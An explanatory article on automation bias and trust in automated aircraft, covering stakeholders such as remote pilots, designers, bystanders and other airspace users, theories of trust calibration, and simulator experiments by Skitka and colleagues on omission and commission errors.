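# Trust in Automated Aircraft: Automation Bias and the Assurance Needed by Operators, Designers, the Public and Other Airspace Users

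## Aircraft automation, the people who must trust it, and what trust means

Aircraft automation is equipment and software that performs flight tasks a pilot would otherwise do. It steers, sets engine power, plans routes, warns of danger and, in some aircraft, lands without help from anyone on board. Airliners have long been heavily automated, and automation has now spread to small private aircraft and aircraft with nobody on board. More people therefore have to decide how far to rely on it. The pilot at the controls, the engineer who designed the system, passengers, people living under the approach path and pilots of nearby aircraft have very unequal information on which to base that decision.

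Pilots can trust automation too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on automated cues instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A pilot may miss a problem because the automation gave no alert (an omission error), or follow a wrong automated instruction without checking it (a commission error). Distrust is also harmful, because a pilot who ignores a correct collision warning gets no protection from it.

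### What the automation does

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold whatever the crew has selected, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. An autothrottle adjusts engine power, usually to hold a speed. The crew enters the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds into the flight management computer, which calculates a path with heights and speeds along it and sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. For much of a long flight, the pilots supervise these systems. A typing error made at the gate may have no visible effect until hours later.

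In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces. Flight-envelope protection resists or blocks inputs that would take the aircraft past set limits of bank, speed or angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air; the wing stalls if it is too large). Some manufacturers make these limits absolute, while others let the pilot exceed them by applying extra force. Both designs depend on sensors, and a faulty sensor can trigger the protection when the aircraft is within its limits.

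Warning systems compare measurements with thresholds and sound an alarm when, for example, the ground is too close or the flaps are in the wrong position for take-off. The pilot still has to decide how to respond. Collision avoidance equipment also tells the pilot what to do. On an airliner, it interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio units that reply with identity and altitude, and uses successive replies to estimate how soon the two aircraft could meet. If the time gets short, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The equipment cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

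A few systems take over the whole flight in an emergency. A passenger can switch on Garmin's Autoland if the pilot collapses, and it then chooses an airport, flies there and lands. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it for another single-engine turboprop on 30 September 2026, according to *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland For Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026).

Engineers specify in advance how conventional aircraft software should respond to its inputs, and then check that it does. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that engineers instead train a machine-learning model on a large collection of data, and the model's behaviour follows from statistical relationships in that data. Anyone judging the product must therefore also judge the data and ask what happens in conditions the data did not contain. The March 2024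 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives several example uses, including a visual landing guidance system, an aid that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot, and automatic taxiing. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) identified more than a dozen companies working on AI products for the cockpit, including one with a camera-based aid for spotting hazards in the air. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) covered an event in Cologne where some of this technology was demonstrated publicly.

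### One cargo flight, four groups

A single-engine turboprop with nobody aboard might carry freight from a city airport to a small town while a remote pilot supervises it from a ground station. On the way, it would cross airspace where people fly light aircraft for pleasure or training. Some of these aircraft have no transponder, and their pilots talk to no controller and avoid each other by looking out of the window. The cargo aircraft has no one aboard to look out, so it would need a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other traffic and keeps clear of it.

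Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, plans to fly cargo in automated Cessna Caravans from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado, under a federal trial programme. The company says the autopilot stays on from taxi to landing, and the detect-and-avoid system combines radar with ACAS X, the FAA's newer collision-avoidance software. *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026) reports that the remote pilot is responsible for the aircraft's safety and answers air traffic control over a link that uses two satellite networks and, near airports, ground radio. In October 2026 the company demonstrated a Caravan at Albuquerque and said the aircraft had taxied, taken off and landed autonomously, according to *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026). AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque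 Sunport* points out that the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was on board. This is a large gap, because a flight with a pilot ready to take over is quite a different test from a flight without one.

An operator is anyone who uses or supervises the automation, including a pilot on board or an air traffic controller. Here the operator is the remote pilot. Operators see the system at work, but a remote pilot sees only what the link delivers, such as the aircraft's position, its status and a display of detected traffic, and cannot feel vibration or smell smoke. The remote pilot can control the aircraft, but only through the same link. Unlike a pilot on board, a remote pilot is not physically at risk if the aircraft crashes, but can lose a licence and a livelihood and may have to live with someone's death.

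Designers know the system's requirements, its test results and the failures they have analysed. They have by far the most control, because they set what the aircraft may do by itself and when it must request human help. They don't see the conditions on a given flight, such as a student pilot straying across the route with the sun behind her. They stand to lose money and reputation, but they also profit if everyone else trusts the aircraft, so outsiders have reason to want their evidence checked.

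A freight flight has no passengers, but it has bystanders, people on the ground who bear risk or nuisance from an aircraft without having chosen to. They hear it, see it overhead and read about it. They can only complain or vote, whereas a passenger can at least decline to buy a ticket. An accident could kill them, though they are more likely to be disturbed by noise. The evidence that reaches them can be unusual. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, remarks that this was irrelevant to regulators, although the public might well count it in the aircraft's favour.

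The pilots of the light aircraft are among the other airspace users, whose safety depends on the automation of an aircraft they do not fly. One of them may see a Caravan ahead and be unable to tell whether anyone is in it or whether its radar has detected her. She controls only her own aircraft, but she may die if the Caravan's system fails. Her behaviour also affects the outcome. Tate makes this point about self-driving cars, whose safety depends on how the drivers around them behave, and therefore on what those drivers expect the cars to do. In the air, a pilot who expects the cargo aircraft to hold its course may turn into the path it takes to avoid her.

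The person in this example who perhaps has the most to lose has less evidence to judge by than almost anyone else. A regulator can demand the designers' evidence on her behalf, which is a good part of the case for having one.

### Trust and its neighbours

MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) gives a vocabulary for these differences. MITRE is an American non-profit organisation that runs an aviation research centre for the FAA. Its framework separates people, machine and environment, and puts people first. Their view of a system varies with their role, which may be operator, developer, acquirer, regulator or society at large. The framework has no separate role for other airspace users. In every role, people judge from what they can observe, what others show them, and their own experience and culture. In MITRE's example, a teenager who grew up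 with tablets is more likely to have confidence in a self-parking car than a man in his sixties who still changes his own oil, although the car parks equally well for both.

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what they need in a situation where they could be harmed if it does not. Trustworthiness is the system's actual competence for the authority it has been given, whether or not anyone perceives it. Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness. Reliance, which MITRE does not define, is the behavior of letting the automation act, or following its advice, without an independent check.

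Suppose the cargo aircraft's radar detects other traffic dependably in open air but tends to lose small aircraft against a mountain ridge. A remote pilot who has supervised two hundred uneventful flights believes it detects everything and has stopped comparing its display with other sources. Near the ridge, her trust exceeds the system's trustworthiness, and she relies on it too much. A colleague who has experienced a run of false alarms now cancels every avoidance manoeuvre, including necessary ones. His trust is too low, which can also cause a collision. People may also rely on a system they do not trust. A remote pilot supervising five aircraft may doubt the system but have no time to check it. The light-aircraft pilot must rely on it whatever she believes, unless she chooses not to fly.

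On this definition, trustworthiness depends on how much authority the machine has, so it can fall even when the machine stays the same. Case, in *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*, describes a Caravan that Joby Aviation flew across the United States in stages, with a safety pilot aboard who never touched the controls and a second pilot supervising from the ground, at times from 3,738 km away. If the safety pilot were removed, the software would be identical, but it would need to be more competent to deserve the same trust because nobody on board could correct its mistakes.

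Tate, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation serving the US government, adds a condition that MITRE leaves less explicit. He considers a system fully trustworthy only if the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. A car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom fails that test, however good its software is. Automation bias therefore counts against a design when over-reliance is a predictable response to it, and the manufacturer cannot simply blame careless pilots.

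### Authority earned in steps

MITRE concludes that trust in a system should not exceed its trustworthiness. It restates this as a rule that the authority given to a system should correspond to its demonstrated competence, considering the circumstances and the possible consequences. The rule refers to demonstrated rather than real competence, and people can act only on what has been demonstrated. MITRE concedes that trustworthiness may be hard to observe or measure, and harder as systems grow more complex. It suggests starting with tight limits on what the system may do, so that failures do little harm, and relaxing the limits as confidence grows.

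It offers extended-range twin-engine operations, or ETOPS, as a precedent. Because a twin-engine airliner may lose an engine, the basic rule keeps it within an hour's single-engine flying of an airport where it could land. As an engine's record increased confidence in its reliability, regulators let airlines fly further from such airports. The cargo aircraft might similarly start with flights over empty country with a safety pilot aboard, then fly the same route without one, and only later enter busy airspace.

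The comparison is a good guide to policy, but it is slightly too favourable to automation. When an engine stops in flight, the crew notices and the airline records it, and engines of one type do much the same job every day. Automation can fail without anyone noticing, and a software update changes the system whose record is being kept. The record also reflects the work of both the machine and its supervisor, so a quiet year may mean that the system made no errors or that the remote pilot kept catching them. The number of hours matters too. Case reports that Joby claims more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours. Even if those 800 hours contained no serious failure, the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trouble-free hours) could only show, with 95% confidence, that serious failures happen less often than about once in 270 hours, whereas aviation authorities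 count fatal accidents in light aircraft per 100,000 hours.

So permission has to rest on more than a clean record. It needs assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of expert workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) insist that an assurance argument is useful only in the context it was made for, and that it will look different for different stakeholders. Evidence from an empty desert route, for example, does not show that an aircraft is safe in a valley full of gliders.

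EASA classifies AI-based systems by how much authority they hold. At Level 1, the system assists, and the human decides and carries out every action. At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system can select and carry out actions while the human keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3, advanced automation, the system has full authority, with a human monitoring remotely (Level 3A) or not involved at all (Level 3B). In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for AI that only gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends to Level 3. The scale does not target rule-based software that regulators have already certified, so an ordinary autopilot has no level, even if it controls the aircraft for most of the flight.

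### What each kind of evidence can show

What people believe about automation, what they do with it and how well it works are separate matters, and no single method can measure all three. Theory gives researchers mechanisms to investigate, such as why a run of successes should raise trust or why a busy pilot should check less, but it cannot by itself establish how large an effect is in a real cockpit. Simulator experiments can show cause and effect, because the experimenter can plant a false alert and give the automated aid to only half of the pilots. Their weakness is that the pilots know they are in a simulator. Tate cites a warning from medicine, where AI systems for reading medical images helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. Researchers have attributed this to the laboratory effect, in which people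 behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

Accident investigations deal with real crews in real danger, often with recordings of what they did and said. But because they start from flights that went wrong, they can show how reliance on automation contributed to a crash but not how often the same reliance did no harm. Service records also cover ordinary flights and can show, for example, how often pilots follow resolution advisories, though seldom why. In surveys, researchers ask people directly what they believe, and there is hardly any other way to study bystanders. But the answers are about intentions, and a person who tells an interviewer that he would never board an aircraft without a pilot may decide differently once he sees the ticket price.

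Engineering analysis is the only one of these methods aimed directly at the machine's competence. It can examine combinations of failures too rare or too dangerous to try in flight, but its results are only as good as its assumptions. Some of those assumptions are about people, such as that the remote pilot will notice an alert and respond within a given number of seconds. These have to be checked by observing pilots, because analysis of the machine cannot confirm them.

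## Theories of trust and of automation bias

Engineers who assume that a remote pilot will respond to an alert within ten seconds also assume that the pilot will believe it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people come to trust machines, drawing many of their early ideas from research on trust between people. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) combined the two bodies of research into one account, which NASA researchers have since applied to air taxis and drones.

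### What trust rests on

Lee and See call trust an attitude because people feel it as well as reason about it. They distinguish three kinds of information that support trust. Performance is what the automation does now and has done before. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it to do.

A remote pilot who has watched the cargo aircraft's detect-and-avoid system find two hundred aircraft knows about its performance. If she also knows that the radar has to separate an aircraft's echo from the ground's, she understands something of its process and can predict that the system will have trouble near a mountain ridge before she has flown near one. If the manual tells her that the designers intended the system for open airspace, she knows its purpose. Lee and See expect trust to be more robust when it is based on several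 of these, and trust based on performance alone may collapse after one surprise.

Muir, who did much of the early work on trust in machines, expected it to develop as trust between couples does, from predictability through dependability to faith, a general confidence that the other can be relied on. Her own experiments with Moray, published in 1996 as *Trust in automation. Part II*, did not fit that order. Operators of a simulated process plant had read a description of what the automation was for, and they had faith in it early on. Overall, though, their ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Lee and See conclude that trust does not develop in fixed stages and that people base it on whatever information they have. Pilots usually first encounter a new system in a classroom, where they can learn its purpose but have no record of its performance.

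She can take in this information by three routes. On the analytic route, she weighs the evidence and estimates how likely a good outcome is, which takes time and knowledge. On the analogical route, she puts the system in a familiar category, such as certified systems or systems that colleagues say give false alarms, and trusts it as much as she trusts that category. Passengers mostly depend on this route. They trust an engineer they have never met because they trust the training and regulation behind the profession. Such trust is fragile when events fall outside the category, as when a certified system does something nobody expected.

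The affective route to trust works through feelings, such as unease when the aircraft turns for no obvious reason. Lee and See hold that feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. They cite a 1997 gambling experiment in which healthy volunteers showed a bodily stress response to risky choices, and began to avoid them, before they could say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes showed no such response. The experiment did not involve automation, so applying it to pilots is an inference. A finding closer to aviation is that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, which can raise trust without improving the advice.

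*Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie, treats performance, process and purpose as parts of the operator's mental model, the picture of the system she uses to predict what it will do. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) also describe definitions of trust that begin with an accurate mental model. The NASA team proposes that the closer the operator's model is to the designer's, the better her trust will fit the system, and suggests scoring the match from 0 (unrelated) to 1. This was a research plan that the team had not yet tested. It also assumes that the designer's model is correct. If the designer wrongly believed that the radar worked well near ridges, every pilot who learned the model perfectly would believe it too.

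### Right on average, wrong at the ridge

Lee and See add resolution to calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's competence changes. Suppose the radar finds 99% of light aircraft in clear weather and 80% in heavy rain. A pilot whose trust is nearly the same in both conditions has poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average.

They also distinguish two ways in which trust can be specific. Functional specificity means trusting each part according to its own performance, so a pilot does not trust the radar more because the autopilot holds altitude perfectly. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in competence from moment to moment, falling as the aircraft nears the ridge and rising again beyond it. A pilot whose trust has neither kind of specificity may be well calibrated on average over a month but still trust the automation too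 much or too little during the two minutes when it matters.

In the process-plant experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Operators also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error, which operators could learn to correct. After early failures, trust stayed lower even when reliability improved. Estimates of the reliability below which trust drops sharply range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the setting, so designers cannot apply one safe minimum to every system.

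### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, examined how operators chose between manual and automatic control. The operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in which faults occurred from time to time. Lee and Moray used regression to find what changed the operators' trust, and time-series analysis to describe how the changes unfolded. Leaving out some delayed effects, the model has this general form:

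T(t) = φ·T(t−1) + a·P(t) − b·F(t) + e(t)

T(t) is trust at trial t, P is the plant's performance, F is the size of any fault and e is what the model leaves unexplained. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier trust that carries over. If φ were 0.8, a fault that lowered trust by ten points would leave a deficit of eight points one trial later and about five after three trials. Trust therefore lags behind the machine's recovery, and the lag is a measure of temporal specificity.

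Trust alone did not settle whether operators used the automation, because they weighed it against confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand. A second equation expresses this, where R is how much they use automatic control and S is self-confidence:

R(t) = θ·R(t−1) + k·[T(t) − S(t)] + e(t)

The carry-over θ represents habit, and individual operators also had a standing preference for one mode or the other. Lee and See report that the time-series analysis in Lee and Moray's 1994 follow-up accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The fit is close, but the operators were running a simulated plant where faults were much more frequent than on an airliner.

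If reliance depends on the difference T − S, a pilot with little trust in the autopilot may still leave it on because she has even less confidence in her own hand-flying, and flying less by hand is likely to lower that confidence further. Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

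Reliance also affects what people can learn about the automation. An operator who switches a pump to manual no longer sees how the automatic controller would have handled it, so she may never find out that it has improved. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust did not fully recover after repairs. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust may end up with one always using the automation and the other never using it. Warnings are different because a pilot can ignore a traffic display and still notice whether it was right.

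### Measuring trust

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking operators to report it. Operators give a rating after each trial or complete a questionnaire, such as the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, which has twelve statements, each rated on a seven-point scale. Other questionnaires measure a general disposition to trust. To measure reliance, researchers have to observe behaviour: how long the automation stays on, whether the pilot opens the raw-data page, where she looks, and whether she follows a wrong instruction that the experimenter has planted.

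The two kinds of measure can disagree because several steps separate them. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust contributes to an intention to rely on the system, which may or may not lead to action. Self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of setting up the system also affect the intention. A pilot who intends to use the automation may still not have time to engage it.

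Questionnaire scores can be a misleading guide to how people use automation. In one condition of a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. In experiments with students that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, participants thought that their automated aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They would have appeared distrustful in a survey, yet they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

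Assessing whether trust is calibrated also requires a measure of the system's competence, but trust and competence are measured on different scales. Nobody can say whether a trust rating of five out of seven is too high for a radar that finds 97% of traffic. Researchers can vary the radar's reliability and see whether ratings follow, but that tests resolution (how closely trust tracks changes in competence) rather than calibration. They can also ask people to estimate the failure rate and compare the estimates with the actual rate, but this measures only beliefs about performance.

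### What a flying career can teach

Estimating a failure rate from experience is hopeless when failures are rare. Suppose an automated function fails once per 100,000 flight hours, at random and at a constant rate. A pilot with 10,000 hours, which is a substantial career, should expect 0.1 failures. The probability that she has met none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. If the function were ten times more reliable, her chance of a clean record would be 99%. If it were ten times less reliable, she would still have a 37% chance of one. A career without a failure is therefore almost equally likely with a good system and an excellent one, and it does not even rule out a fairly poor one.

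The other 10% of pilots can't judge the rate from their own experience any better, because someone who has met one failure in 10,000 hours would infer a rate ten times the true one. An airline whose aircraft fly 1.5 million hours a year would expect about fifteen failures annually and could estimate the rate reasonably well, provided that crews noticed and reported them. Pilots therefore have to rely on pooled records and training to calibrate their trust for rare failures, though experience can still teach them about common events, such as nuisance alerts.

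### False alarms and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified how people interact with automation as use, misuse, disuse or abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without proper regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so an airline that investigates only the pilot's misuse may miss an earlier design decision that contributed to it.

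Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that a true danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and that a warning system detects 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 dangers, and the system will detect 99 of them. There will also be 99,900 safe cases, which will produce 999 false alarms. The share of alerts that are true is

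99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

so only about 9% of alerts announce a real danger. The engineer can truthfully call the system 99% accurate, while the pilot finds that ten alerts in eleven are false.

Her distrust accurately reflects what she has seen, but ignoring the alerts would still be a mistake, because an alert raises the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11, which is enough to justify looking outside. Silence from the same system is very strong evidence of safety, since only one of the 98,902 cases without an alert is dangerous. A pilot may therefore have good reason to doubt the alerts and to relax when there are none, which is how omission errors begin. A single rating of trust in the system would not distinguish between these two attitudes.

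To make half the alerts true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about tenfold, to 0.1%, without losing detections. With the same sensors, they can usually reduce false alarms only by raising the threshold, which makes the system miss more dangers. They have reason to set it low, because an unnecessary alert wastes a few seconds while a missed danger can kill people. But each unnecessary alert also makes pilots less likely to respond to the next one, so engineers who ignore this effect will set the threshold too low.

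### Rival explanations of automation bias

The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability but still made errors by following it. Excessive trust, at least in the sense of overestimating reliability, therefore cannot fully explain automation bias, and researchers have proposed several other explanations.

One explanation for automation bias is that people save mental effort. To check an instruction, a pilot must find the underlying measurements, perhaps on another display page, and interpret them. If the instructions are nearly always right, accepting them usually gives the same result with less work, so she accepts them as a rule of thumb. If this is the cause, errors should increase as checking becomes more laborious, and decrease when the raw data appear beside the recommendation or when people know they will have to justify their decisions. People who make commission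 errors would typically not have looked at the contrary evidence.

Another explanation is that people treat the machine as a superior authority because they assume a computer has better data or analyses them better. They may then see that a gauge contradicts the computer and decide that the gauge is wrong. This account predicts that people will make commission errors even with the contrary evidence in plain view, and that they will follow advice less readily if they think it comes from a junior colleague. To separate this account from the effort account, Skitka designed scenarios that made automated and other information equally prominent and stated how reliable each was. Lee and See report a 2002 result in which people rejected automated aids more often than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids. This is evidence against machine authority as a general rule.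 The authority account also explains omission errors less well, because the machine has given no instruction to defer to.

People may instead share responsibility with the machine as they would with a colleague. Psychologists call the human version social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. If pilots treat a monitoring system as another crew member, they would watch less closely when they know it is running, even when they have little else to do and checking is easy. Making one person individually answerable should then help, but adding a second pilot might not. Among Skitka's students, those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission and commission errors, but they said so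 afterwards and may have been explaining their errors to themselves. Students who believed that the aid improved accuracy also made more errors, so the correlations do not separate this explanation from the one based on authority. Lee and See, however, describe an experiment from 2000 whose results suggested that operators see responsibility as shared when they delegate to a person, but as finally their own when they delegate to automation.

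The remaining explanation is limited attention, which Parasuraman and Manzey put at the centre of an integrated model in 2010. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process. People's readiness to monitor less, called complacency potential, depends on how reliable and consistent the system is and on their experience and attitude to technology. Whether they do monitor less depends on the situation, above all on whether other tasks compete for their attention. They may then fail to look at the raw data, or look without taking them in. As long as the automation works, neither lapse has any visible consequence, and their readiness to monitor less increases. When it fails, they may make an omission or a commission error, and the experience makes them more careful.

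Every uneventful flight encourages pilots to monitor less, but few pilots experience a failure that would correct this. At one failure per 100,000 hours, only about one pilot in ten would encounter one in 10,000 hours of flying. The model predicts that people will miss more failures when they have several tasks than when they only monitor, and more when reliability is constant than when it varies. It also predicts that experience will not protect experts who have only seen the automation work. Simulator experiments have tested each of these predictions. However, the model includes so many contributing factors that it can fit a wide range of results after the fact. Its prediction about competing tasks provides the strongest test.

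Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that attentional capacity shrinks when workload falls. A pilot in a quiet cruise would then have less attention available than a moderately busy one, and would cope badly if she suddenly had to take over a problem from the automation. The limited-attention account predicts almost the opposite, that a quiet cruise should be the easiest time to notice a fault. Both accounts could be right about different moments, since noticing a fault and dealing with it are different tasks.

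*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates human performance with a connectionist computer model, in which simple linked units learn by adjusting the strength of their links. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the influence of variable reliability and of task complexity, and the benefit of returning control to the operator from time to time. This suggests that ordinary learning may be enough to produce complacency, without laziness or deference. But the experimental findings came before the model, and reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones.

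### Whether rare checking is a mistake

All these accounts try to explain reduced checking, and most treat it as a fault. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes this passage in a discussion of whether the word is useful to accident investigators. In Moray and Inagaki's view, a person who seldom checks a very reliable system may be dividing her attention sensibly. Moray later called such monitoring eutactic, meaning it strikes the best balance between the effort of checking and the probability of failure.

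A simple cost model shows why the objection has force. Let each check cost c in attention taken from other work, let faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and let an undetected fault cost d for each hour it lasts. If the pilot checks every τ hours, a fault goes unnoticed for τ/2 hours on average, and her total cost per hour is

C(τ) = c/τ + λ·d·τ/2

which is lowest when τ = √(2c/λd). If the system becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. A perfectly rational pilot will also miss some faults, namely those that arise just after one check and do their damage before the next. A missed fault is therefore not proof of complacency. To show complacency, an investigator would have to establish how often the pilot checked and how often she should have.

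Defenders of the concept accepted that standard and tried to meet it. Researchers can compare the information people consult with the information they would need to verify the automation's advice, and Parasuraman and Manzey drew on experiments of this kind in which people consulted too little. The argument from rational monitoring also explains commission errors poorly, because a pilot with a contradictory gauge in front of her saves almost no effort by disregarding it.

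The best checking interval also depends on λ, which a pilot cannot learn from her own flying. If she takes a clean career as proof that the function never fails, she will set λ close to zero and, reasoning soundly from a wrong estimate, hardly check at all. Only someone with the pooled records can supply a better estimate, so the checking interval is as much a matter for the airline and the designer as for her.

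The model also does not specify whose effort and harm to count. A remote pilot supervising five aircraft does all the checking, which takes attention and causes fatigue, but would suffer only part of the harm from a collision. The pilot of a light aircraft nearby does none of the checking but could be killed if a fault is missed, so she would want more frequent checks than the remote pilot has reason to make.

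## Simulator experiments on automation bias

Few pilots encounter a rare failure in service, so researchers program failures into simulated aids and count how often people miss a problem or follow bad advice. They also need to know how well people perform without an aid to determine whether the aid caused those errors.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison on a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers in two groups. Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in much more detail.

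### The same events with and without an aid

Each student completed eight "flights" of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. A small square crossed a map elsewhere on the screen, and they had to press a button whenever it passed a waypoint. They also had to watch four gauges and press the matching button when a gauge entered its red zone, or a reset button if three did so at once.

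Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Both groups faced the same 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, missed six, and gave wrong instructions for the other six.

On average, aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Dividing by the number of opportunities gives the omission rate:

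2.44 / 6 ≈ 41%

Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six events, or 3%. Aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so the commission rate was

3.92 / 6 ≈ 65%

The 65% commission rate cannbe compared with an unaided figure, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. Skitka's discussion also gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events, but the averages give 59%. The 65% accuracy figure may be a mistake, since it matches the commission rate.

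Both rates describe what people did once the aid had failed. To estimate how often a danger gets past both machine and human, an engineer multiplies the chance that the machine fails by the chance that the human then misses the problem. If a detect-and-avoid system failed to show one aircraft in a thousand and the remote pilot missed 41% of those, both would miss about four aircraft in ten thousand. An engineer who assumed a 3% miss rate, measured in people working without an aid, would underestimate how often both miss an aircraft by a factor of nearly 14.

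The averages hide large differences between students. Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, one followed none of the six wrong instructions and nine followed all of them. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each instruction, only about three would have followed all six, so some were evidently much more willing than others to follow the aid.

### What the aid was worth

On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses and unaided students 71.85. Unaided students did better only on the 12 events on which the aid failed, and over all 100 events the aided group still averaged 88.67 correct responses to their 83.68. The abstract of the published paper nevertheless leads with the superior performance of people without automation, and Aviation Today took the results as a warning about modern cockpit design.

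Any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an unannounced event, whereas the 88 ordinary events required the correct press. This difference may explain why unaided students scored 97% on the unannounced events and 82% on the ordinary ones, and it suggests that the aid helped partly by telling students which button to press. The groups can be compared fairly within each set of events, but the percentages are not comparable across the sets.

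Whether the aid did more good than harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. The aid added about eleven correct responses on ordinary events and removed about six on the events where it failed, assuming that unaided students made no errors on the events with wrong instructions, as the totals imply. If all errors are equally serious, that is a net gain of about five correct responses. If an error during a failure is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one, the aid did net harm. Shutting down a healthy engine, for example, may create an emergency, whereas a late radio call does little damage. However, this aid failed on 12% of events, and one that failed less often would have had a larger advantage.

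Students with the aid did not track the target any better, and they found the work just as hard. If they had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved. This result fits the idea that people make less effort when they share a job with a machine, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that competing tasks draw their attention away.

Another experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students, found somewhat lower error rates. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions (54%). These averages include students who worked in pairs or had extra training, so the experiment was not an exact repetition, but the errors were clearly not limited to one group of students.

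### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

The experimenters recorded only button presses in the flight task, so they could not tell whether students who followed a wrong instruction had missed the gauge readings or had seen and disregarded them. Skitka also gave people written scenarios that described the contradiction, and asked them to choose between the conflicting sources.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner and hearing a bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1.

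The average was 0.01, which indicates no preference. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Scenarios about a car (69 students) and a nuclear reactor (61 students) gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, and that they do not discount contrary evidence once they have it. This supports the explanation that people are saving mental effort rather than deferring to the machine.

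The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the students were given the reliabilities in writing and did not have to operate a joystick. They showed that people can weigh two sources fairly when the sources are presented side by side, but their choices do not establish what the students in the flight task saw. An average of zero can also hide opposite leanings. In the airliner scenario, the scores clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, which correspond to following the computer in twelve and in six of the 18 choices. Some people may therefore defer to computers while about as many distrust them.

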